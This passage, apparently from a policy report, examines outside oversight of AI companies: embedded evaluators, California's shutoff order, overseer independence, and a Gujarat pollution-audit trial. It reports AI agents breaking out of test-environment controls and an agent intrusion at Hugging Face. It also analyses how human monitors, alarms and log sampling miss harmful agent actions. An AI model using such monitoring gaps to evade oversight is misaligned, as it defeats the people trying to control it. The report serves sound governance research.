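Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, identify seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle.

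| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three areas |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
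| When do they examine things? | When the company chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Throughout, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
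| Where do unresolved concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government for particularly serious cases |

The November agreements are strongest on alignment. None of the four assignments clearly covers the security controls that keep agents inside their test environments, and those controls failed in July. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of this kind of assessment. They expect companies to be reluctant, because a description of the controls would help anyone trying to get around them. Secure access on company premises is therefore more important for this kind of assessment than for others.

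They argue for continuous assessment because a company's systems change too fast for occasional visits. Staff give agents new tools, alter the monitoring and start using new models, so a report may soon be out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check that a fix still works months later. And if a company decides when to invite evaluators, it may do so mainly when it expects a good result.

However, evaluators who share an office with company staff for years may lose their detachment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that other evaluators from outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, they would accept regular visits that last as long as the work requires, and further visits after important events. They consider this a stopgap because nobody would be watching between visits.

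They want the company to see each report before publication and to have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The company would then publish its response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting any important ones.

They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company stop publication altogether. The clause might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would most benefit those with the most to hide. In their final recommendations, they favour a guarantee that companies cannot block the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has separately proposed minimum conditions for credible assessments.

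The last question, about escalation, matters most for a custodian. METR's public report on its March visit describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix the weaknesses, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones. Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee formally responsible for the company's response. That employee may lack the authority or incentive to impose an expensive repair, so evaluators could then go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. If these failed, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body.

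### What the access costs a company

Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators who work on site will learn things a company would rather keep secret. They may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and employees may tell them about concerns they have not raised with managers. A company can limit leaks by issuing its own laptops, supervising access, checking what leaves the building and requiring evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee who can move directly to a rival.

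To give evaluators deep remote access to a model, a company has to expose sensitive systems over the internet, where someone with stolen passwords might reach them. A supervised room in the company's office may be a safer way to provide the same depth of access.

Legal exposure is harder to reduce. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that lets evaluators write frankly about its failures could likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit. Evaluators can agree to warn the company about demands for documents and to seek confidential treatment, but they cannot promise that a court will grant it.

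While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that take part bear this risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies will largely have to accept it, since an assessment that could never reveal anything damaging would give no assurance. They are right about the purpose of an assessment, but a company may still decide not to volunteer. A law requiring every leading developer to admit evaluators would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

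Assessments also take up the time of company staff, who have to vet the evaluators, set up their access and answer their questions. Tests on live systems can also set off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues expect the relative burden to be greater for the evaluators, because few organisations are qualified to do this work. Placing a team the size of Apollo's at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 specialists, many of whom would have to leave other safety research.

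### California's order

California may eventually require AI companies to give outside evaluators access. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. Earlier that month he signed legislation under which the state will certify "independent verification organizations" to review AI models and recommend ways to reduce their risks. The legislation also sets independence standards for AI auditors.

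The order requires a state agency to put these laws into effect sooner and consult national experts on further measures. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes the main proposals. One would require leading AI companies to admit independent third parties to verify the companies' safety frameworks and assess their safety tests. Another would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. The experts will also consider whether the state's definition of a critical safety incident should cover losses of control like the one at OpenAI.

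Newsom has changed position on the shutoff, an idea that comes from a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 23 September he named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

California's order gave state agencies until 16 November to make their recommendations (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). It directs those agencies, not the companies, so the state would probably need new legislation before it could force a developer to admit outside evaluators.

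The two main proposals would be more powerful together. An evaluator inside a company could spot a danger but would be unable to shut the system down, and a company with a shutoff might miss the danger or not want to act on it. As the governor's office has described them, the proposals do not give outside verifiers any authority over the shutoff. If California allowed a verifier to use it for a short, limited period, the state would create something very close to a custodian.

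### How close an embedded evaluator comes to a custodian

The evaluators at OpenAI have better access than most outsiders but lack two things that the working definition of a custodian requires. They do not have continuing responsibility, since their assignments end after weeks or months. Under the terms they have described, they also have no power to stop a test, delay a release or take a concern to a regulator. Their strongest option is to warn the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

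The arrangement that Charnock and colleagues recommend would come much closer to a custodianship. Its evaluators would stay indefinitely, and they would have some power to act, through a right to take unresolved dangers to a government body. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the harm develops.

In the hospital example, the faulty update ranked about one extra patient too low each day. Suppose an embedded evaluator, rather than a custodian, had found the fault on 5 June and had to go first to the hospital's safety officer, then to its board and then to the authority. If each step took a week and nobody acted until the last, the update would have ranked about 20 more patients too low. At OpenAI, only four days passed between the restart of the tests on 7 July and the start of the break-in, so an evaluator there would have needed almost immediate access to someone who could stop the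 tests.

If evaluators held that power themselves, companies would be less willing to invite them, and a mistaken order could waste an expensive training run. Evaluators would also face the same self-review problem as an auditor who can switch a system off.

A law could give outside evaluators some influence over dangerous work without letting them issue orders. Charnock and colleagues point out that American slaughterhouses may process animals for human food only while a federal inspector is present, so the work stops if the inspector leaves. A similar rule could bar a developer from running its riskiest tests unless an outside evaluator was on duty. It would suit tests that the company can schedule, but not the hospital's software, because an emergency department has to stay open even when no inspector is there.

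## Can people keep watch over a system that works faster than they do?

People cannot check everything a fast AI system does, so a custodian has to choose what to check. Experiments suggest that even careful people miss many of the faults in what they review.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates how much a human monitor might have to read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the log of the agents' actions contains more than 17,000 events. At one minute each, a person would need about 283 hours, or 35 eight-hour working days, to read them once. The agents acted over about three days, so keeping pace with them would have taken four people reading at a time, around the clock.

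A nurse could check every ranking the triage software makes, because the emergency department sees only about seven patients an hour. But the old version already ranked about 13 patients a day too low, and the faulty update added only about one more, so the nurse could still miss the change.

### Automation bias and fading attention

Two separate human weaknesses limit how well people can carry out a duty to watch. The first is automation bias, which makes people rely too much on automated output and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It affects people who are looking directly at an answer. For example, a doctor sees the software's diagnosis and stops looking for signs of anything else.

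The second is a loss of vigilance. People monitoring for a rare signal are more likely to miss it the rarer it is and the longer they watch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this well-documented result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem, "approval fatigue", in which users whose AI agent keeps asking for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve.

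Both weaknesses have causes beyond laziness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a system works well, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may fall into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Overseers therefore tend to pay less attention to more reliable systems.

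Better software can still be the right choice for a hospital, even if its overseer becomes complacent. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 8% of cases and its overseer catches half of them, so 4% get through. If a better system makes mistakes in 1% of cases and a complacent overseer catches only a tenth of them, 0.9% get through. Patients are safer with the second system, but almost all of their safety comes from the software. If an update makes the software worse, the overseer is unlikely to catch many of the extra mistakes.

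### What the experiments found

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an older experiment that shows how large automation bias can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. But the product was imaginary, and a hospital would probably not keep a real one that was wrong so often.

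Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some AI-trained doctors received erroneous advice from a chatbot and could choose whether to use it. The chatbot was ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. These doctors' accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk about the research. KAUST says the comparison group had no assistance, but the trial's abstract says it received error-free advice. If the abstract is right, part of the 14-point difference reflects the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

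Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on analysing tissue samples, AI advice improved people's performance overall, and automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their jobs than when online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. An experienced triage nurse may therefore do better than the laboratory figures suggest.

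In the experiment closest to a custodian's work, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants could read, edit and test the code themselves, and the researchers had told them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

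Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the fault and about six minutes on the others.

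A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and few participants were advanced programmers. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a serious incident will keep an organisation alert for years.

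Warnings about a specific bias may not help much either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional considered 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

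The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory system they favoured men. They often rejected the advice of both systems, even though most would have earned more by always following it, so this was not classic automation bias. But these overrides did not remove the discriminatory system's bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

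The participants were choosing between strangers for a few euros and never learned how their choices turned out, so professionals with real responsibility might behave differently. But the result raises doubts about whether the custodian's warning to the triage nurses after the April review helped, since it gave them a reason to question the software but no better way to tell which rankings were wrong.

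### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer who lacks any one of them cannot reliably reduce risk.

| Condition | What it means | How a triage nurse might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | The nurse can correct a ranking on the screen, but the queue does not change |
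| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Nobody has told the nurse about the April update |
| Self-control | The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out | The nurse is exhausted at the end of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | The nurse cares most about meeting a target for waiting times |

The third condition covers inattention as well as tiredness. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. An employer who designs such a job is responsible for the result, which the overseer cannot prevent by being more conscientious.

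Well-meant rules can also weaken an overseer. If nurses must write a report each time they override the software, but not when they accept its ranking, they have a reason to accept doubtful rankings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A hospital should make it as easy to reject a ranking as to accept it.

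Gaube and colleagues make these conditions more practical. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. The custodian had trouble interpreting the April figures.

They also warn that AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A nurse who has ranked patients unaided for ten years can recognise a strange ranking, but one who has always worked with the software may not be able to. The hospital could have nurses rank some patients without the software every week, which would preserve their skill and provide rankings to compare with the software's. Adding more overseers is a less certain remedy. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found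 a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

### Why compliance is hard to test

A regulator cannot easily check whether people meet these conditions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. An inspector could use a checklist to record whether the overseer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and measure how many faults they catch.

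Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation can pass one without having effective oversight. The programmers who missed 43 of 71 silent faults would have done well on such a list, since they had basic training, a warning and full power to change the code. Measuring how busy overseers look would be no better. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who caught a fault spent 62% of the time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

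Experiments can directly measure whether people catch faults, but they take far more time. Suppose a regulator plants 20 faults among the records of fictional patients and requires a nurse to find at least 14. A nurse who normally catches 80% of faults would pass about 91% of the time, while one who catches half would pass only about 6% of the time. The test distinguishes the two nurses well, but if only one record in a hundred contains a fault, each nurse has to review 2,000 records. At three minutes per record, this takes 100 hours. The regulator could save time by making faults more common, but the test would no longer measure whether the nurse stays alert when faults are rare.

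Langer and colleagues add that the results may not carry over to another workplace, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test after the software or staff change. Some risks also have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. The researchers warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

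They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. A custodian could run the experiments with less extra work by planting a few fictional cases in each month's review, so that the evidence builds up during ordinary work.

### Sampling, alarms and AI readers

A custodian who cannot read everything can read a random sample, wait for an alarm, or have another AI system read the record.

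Sampling is the simplest method. A 1% sample of the Hugging Face log is 170 actions, which one person could read in under three hours. But if only one action in the log was harmful, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it. If the log contains k harmful actions and the custodian reads a share s of it, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Harmful actions among 17,000 | Chance that a 1% sample misses them all | Chance that a 10% sample misses them all |
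|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically zero |

The table assumes that the reader recognises every harmful action in the sample. The programmers fixed only 39% of silent faults. If readers recognise harmful actions at the same rate, a reader checking a 1% sample would catch none of 100 harmful actions about two-thirds of the time. An action may also look harmless on its own, with its purpose clear only from the actions before and after it. A custodian should therefore sample whole sequences of actions, even though this means reading fewer separate samples.

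Random samples suit recurring faults, such as the triage software's, because the custodian needs to know how common those faults are, but sampling gives little protection against a single disastrous act.

An alarm directs a person's attention to particular cases. The crudest kind makes an AI agent stop for approval at set intervals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At one request every ten steps, a job of 17,000 steps would produce 1,700 requests for approval, and few people would read the last hundred as carefully as the first.

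Selective alarms interrupt people less often, but most alerts may still be false when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 17 of the 17,000 actions are harmful, and an alarm catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will go off about 355 times, and only about 15 of those alerts will be real. A person who has dismissed 20 false alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the next alert too.

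Making an alarm more sensitive can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each alert and finds that the safest policy sends fewer actions for review than it could. Because the result comes from a model rather than observations of people, a hospital cannot use it to work out how many alerts a nurse can handle. But it shows why a custodian should limit alerts and track how many turn out to be real.

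Another, more basic weakness of alarms is that they respond only to what someone thought to look for. The provider could have set the triage software to flag missing blood pressure readings, but nobody expected short notes to cause a problem.

AI readers can cover the whole record. Hugging Face used AI to analyse all 17,000 events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its AI-assisted monitoring had also helped to detect the intrusion. An AI reader does not get bored, and a custodian can test it on thousands of planted faults at little cost, which would be impractical with a nurse.

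An AI that reads logs for a custodian may share the blind spots of the system it checks, especially if both use the same underlying model. It can also be unavailable during an incident. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse a log because it contained real attack commands, so the company switched to an open model on its own computers. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

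The custodian still has to decide whether to believe the AI reader's summary, which brings back automation bias. Better presentation may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an AI agent shows its user and tested the new version on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

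For a large log, the best approach is probably to have an AI system read everything and a person read whatever it flags, plus a random sample of what it clears. If the person reads 300 cleared actions and finds nothing wrong, the custodian can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared actions are harmful. In a log of 17,000 actions, that could still leave more than 160 harmful ones undetected.

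### Independence from the system itself

An overseer can be free of the company's influence and still depend on the AI system for everything they know about it. Shankar S proposes a test for this in a 2026 response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The test is whether what triggers the overseer's attention, the information they receive and their means of interrupting the system are each independent of that system. If any of them is not, the organisation should treat the oversight as part of the system and make up for the weakness in another way.

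The consultation report gives examples that fail. In one, a person steps in when the AI system reports low confidence in its answer. This alert is useful for cases that are difficult for the system, but it will never go off when the system is wrong and reports high confidence. Shankar S adds that if many banks rely on alerts from the same model, one flaw could impair both their decisions and their ability to notice the problem at once.

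Information can fail the test in more ordinary ways. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an AI agent was supposed to order one pizza, and the participant added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket on the website held only two. The participant could have caught the mistake by checking the website, but not by reading the log more carefully.

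The custodian's arrangements for the triage software mostly pass.

| What must be independent | An arrangement that fails | The custodian's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for attention | The software flags rankings it is unsure about | A monthly review of randomly chosen visits, half of them with interpreters |
| Information | The software's explanation of its own ranking | Senior nurses rank the patients again without seeing the software's answer |
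| Means of interruption | A stop button that works only while the software is responding normally | An archived version, and nurses who can rank patients without any software |

Hiding the software's answer from the senior nurses matters because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, people who see a system's output first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. But the nurses' information is not fully independent, because they work from the same short notes that misled the software. If the notes had misled the senior nurses too, the nurses would have agreed with the software, and the monthly figures would have looked normal. The custodian should also compare the rankings with what happened to patients later, such as who needed intensive care.

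If the provider ran the software only on its own servers, the hospital could not switch to the archived version without the provider's help. The nurses are the more dependable fallback, as long as they still practise ranking patients themselves.

The test doesn't measure whether the oversight is effective. A custodian who reviewed ten random visits a year would pass all three parts and find almost nothing. The test also doesn't cover pressure from other people, such as the overseer's employer.

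## What makes an overseer independent?

An overseer is independent if the company it watches cannot freely choose or dismiss it, control its income, decide what it sees, stop it from publishing, or punish it for unwelcome findings. Much of this depends on the formal rules in place when the overseer is appointed. Those rules determine how much a person stands to lose by writing an honest report, but they cannot make anyone competent or brave, and an overseer that starts out independent may gradually come to side with the company.

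### Five ways to put pressure on an overseer

A company that chooses its own overseer can pick a lenient one, and it can pressure a strict one by threatening not to renew the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for favourable auditors. A firmer rule would give the choice to someone else and allow dismissal only for stated reasons, such as misconduct. In the hospital example, the custodian's order of June 2028 embarrassed both the hospital and the software provider. If the contract had come up for renewal in July, they could have quietly replaced the custodian with a more lenient one. A four-year term that only the market surveillance authority could end early would have prevented this.

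Money can also make an overseer less independent. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that needs a steady flow of work from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments. Banning fees that depend on the findings removes the most direct incentive, but an evaluator on a flat fee may still worry about next year's contract. The hospital could remove that worry by depositing four years' fees with a third party before the custodian starts work.

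An overseer with a secure job and income still depends on the company if the company selects the evidence. When METR's investigators first visited OpenAI, they had only the 285 records OpenAI had selected. If the overseer has a general right to whatever is "reasonably necessary", as in the Illinois law, the company can dispute each request. A right to see whatever the company's own risk staff can see is easier to enforce, because the company cannot narrow it without also hampering its own employees.

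The European Commission has drafted a rule of this kind for its own evaluations of general-purpose models. The AI Act mentions only access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the draft specifies that these means include the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the provider's employees have.

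A company that can block publication of an overseer's findings gets credit for inviting the overseer without having to answer for those findings. The usual remedy is to publish by default, with only a short list of exceptions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, also starts from maximum transparency.

Evaluators have not always been able to insist on this. In a pilot with several AI companies in early 2026, METR sent participants a draft one week before publication for notice, not approval. But METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had offered them a "silent exit option", partly to preserve good relations. It also acknowledges that some details supporting its main claims were redacted without any note to readers. METR had judged, subjectively by its own account, that these details did not affect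 its conclusions about risk.

Finally, a company can punish an overseer after the report is out, by suing or by refusing access next time. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", legal protections for good-faith auditing and safety research that apply only to auditors who follow established good practice. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Refusing access is harder to identify as retaliation than a lawsuit is, because the company can claim that it preferred another evaluator. The best protection against it is to take the choice of evaluator away from the company.

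### Three sets of conditions

On 18 September 2026, evaluators responded to the companies' promises of access with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions concern independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. More than 200 people have signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

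Yoshino and Lemos have a different kind of overseer in mind, a standing body like Meta's Oversight Board. They want members from many parts of the world, and standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient.

Of the three sets of rules, only the AI Act's rules for notified bodies, set out in *Article 31* (AI Act Service Desk), have legal force. National authorities may approve only bodies that meet these rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 30 Notification Procedure*). If there is reason to doubt that a body still meets them, the European Commission must investigate where necessary (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*).

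| | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Yoshino and Lemos | The AI Act's Article 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator; no rule on who chooses it | The body controls its own membership; fixed, staggered terms; removal only for cause | Independence from the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system |
| Money | No pay that depends on findings; no other significant business with the company | Irrevocable funding | No consultancy that might conflict with independence; no rule on fees |
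| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | No rule | No rule in this article |
| Publication | Methods, findings and terms, with limited redactions | Reasoned decisions, which the company must answer in public | Staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the national authority that approves the body |
| Reprisal | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits; funding that continues after bad findings | No penalties for decisions the company dislikes | Compulsory liability insurance, but no protection from reprisal |

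Yoshino and Lemos give the most protection against dismissal. Staggered terms end in different years, so nobody can replace the whole body at once, whereas the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees could all end within a year. But a body that chooses its own members is independent of the public as well as the company. If it filled vacancies with like-minded friends, the rules on removal would make them hard to replace. A regulator or court could review appointments without choosing the members itself.

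Article 31 restricts what notified bodies do more tightly than how they earn their money. Their staff may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems. But for most assessments under the Act, a provider may choose among the notified bodies, so a body with a reputation for leniency could attract more customers. The EU's 2008 template for product laws forbids assessment bodies from linking their assessors' pay to the number or results of assessments. Article 31 does not repeat that rule, although it requires procedures to safeguard impartiality.

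The letter has the best rule on access, and it alone asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. A company would find it harder to win over four evaluators than one. But the letter lets companies choose the evaluators, and the signatories cannot enforce any of their conditions. Transluce founded and chairs the forum behind the letter, and Transluce's chief executive was a signatory. Yet two months later, Transluce accepted much weaker terms at OpenAI. If it had insisted on every condition, it might have had no access at all.

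### How much may a company redact?

The three sets of conditions conflict most over secrecy. The letter would let a company redact material only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Amodei's September proposal also allowed redaction of commercially sensitive material, and OpenAI's terms with METR covered almost anything that was not already public. Yoshino and Lemos do not discuss redaction, but an overseer who must publish reasons cannot leave out the main facts.

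Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer cut its safety tests short by three weeks to release a model before a rival did. Under the letter, the evaluator could publish this, since a release date is not intellectual property. Under Amodei's terms, the developer could not object merely because the finding was embarrassing, but it might argue that its release plans were commercially sensitive. Under OpenAI's terms with METR, the developer could redact the finding. A notified body bound by Article 31 could tell the national authority that approved it, but not the public.

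Article 31 requires strict secrecy because a notified body may examine products from competing companies, which would be reluctant to hand over their technical documents if the body could publish them. The public still learns whether a product passed. A custodian would need to disclose more than that, because patients need to know about faults in a system that is already in use.

More access also tends to mean more secrecy, because companies that open up more of their systems will want more control over what is published. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the complete version to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This makes it harder for a company to hide a finding, provided that the evaluator, not the company, sends the full report.

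FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that also does paid consulting, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it may withhold a result that would cause clear harm, such as an unpatched security hole, but not to spare a particular company competitive harm. However, it signs non-disclosure agreements, which often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models.

None of the three sets of conditions provides for an outsider to settle a dispute over redaction. A company with the final say can cite security to remove findings that are merely embarrassing, while an evaluator with the final say could help an attacker through a single misjudgement. A regulator or a retired judge with the right clearance could read the redacted and unredacted versions and rule within, say, 30 days.

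### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Who pays an overseer can greatly change what the overseer reports, according to a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on the trial, which covered 473 industrial plants, most of them in textiles (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

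In 1996, Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The safeguards looked reasonable on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

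Plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 and paid about $480 (24,000 rupees) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800 (40,000 rupees). At those prices, some auditors were probably making up their readings.

The researchers kept this system for 240 plants and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
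- Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the usual system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the repeat measurements showed that only 41% were. Auditors most often reported a figure just below the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

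About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if extreme readings are capped. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

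Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time. Reports by the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the legal limit when the plant was in the new system. The reform therefore gave existing auditors an incentive to report honestly and did not just attract more honest ones.

The trial cannot establish how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe from the plant. Auditors would also still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants chose them.

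### What carries over to AI

AI companies also usually choose their evaluators, which creates the same conflict of interest. Gujarat's original safeguards of certification, technical qualifications and a limit on consecutive years did not produce honest reports while plants chose and paid the auditors. Article 31 also relies heavily on approval and qualifications. European regulators may enforce it better, but they should not expect those safeguards to make up for a bad payment system.

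Measurements are harder to repeat in some kinds of AI oversight than in others. A second team can rerun a test on a stored version of a model, or have different nurses rank the same triage records. Repeating an interview with an anxious engineer is harder, as is checking a judgement that a company's safety culture is poor. An accuracy bonus for these harder kinds of work might reward evaluators for agreeing with one another.

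The number of assessments also matters. If every plant has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who lies about ten plants has an 11% chance of avoiding a repeat visit to any of them. An AI evaluator who lies about its only client would have an 80% chance. Because there are so few leading AI developers, a second team would need to check part of almost every assessment.

Random assignment would also be awkward for AI companies because there are few evaluators and their skills differ. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. OpenAI's November programme has four organisations, and a random draw might assign experts on the inner workings of models to examine network security. An outside panel could instead match evaluators to the work, so long as the company had no vote. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a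 client, which would suit audits of AI companies.

Honest reports also need to have consequences. When Gujarat's regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. That probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up. An AI developer that faced only the Illinois law's first penalty of at most $1 million might change very little after a truthful report.

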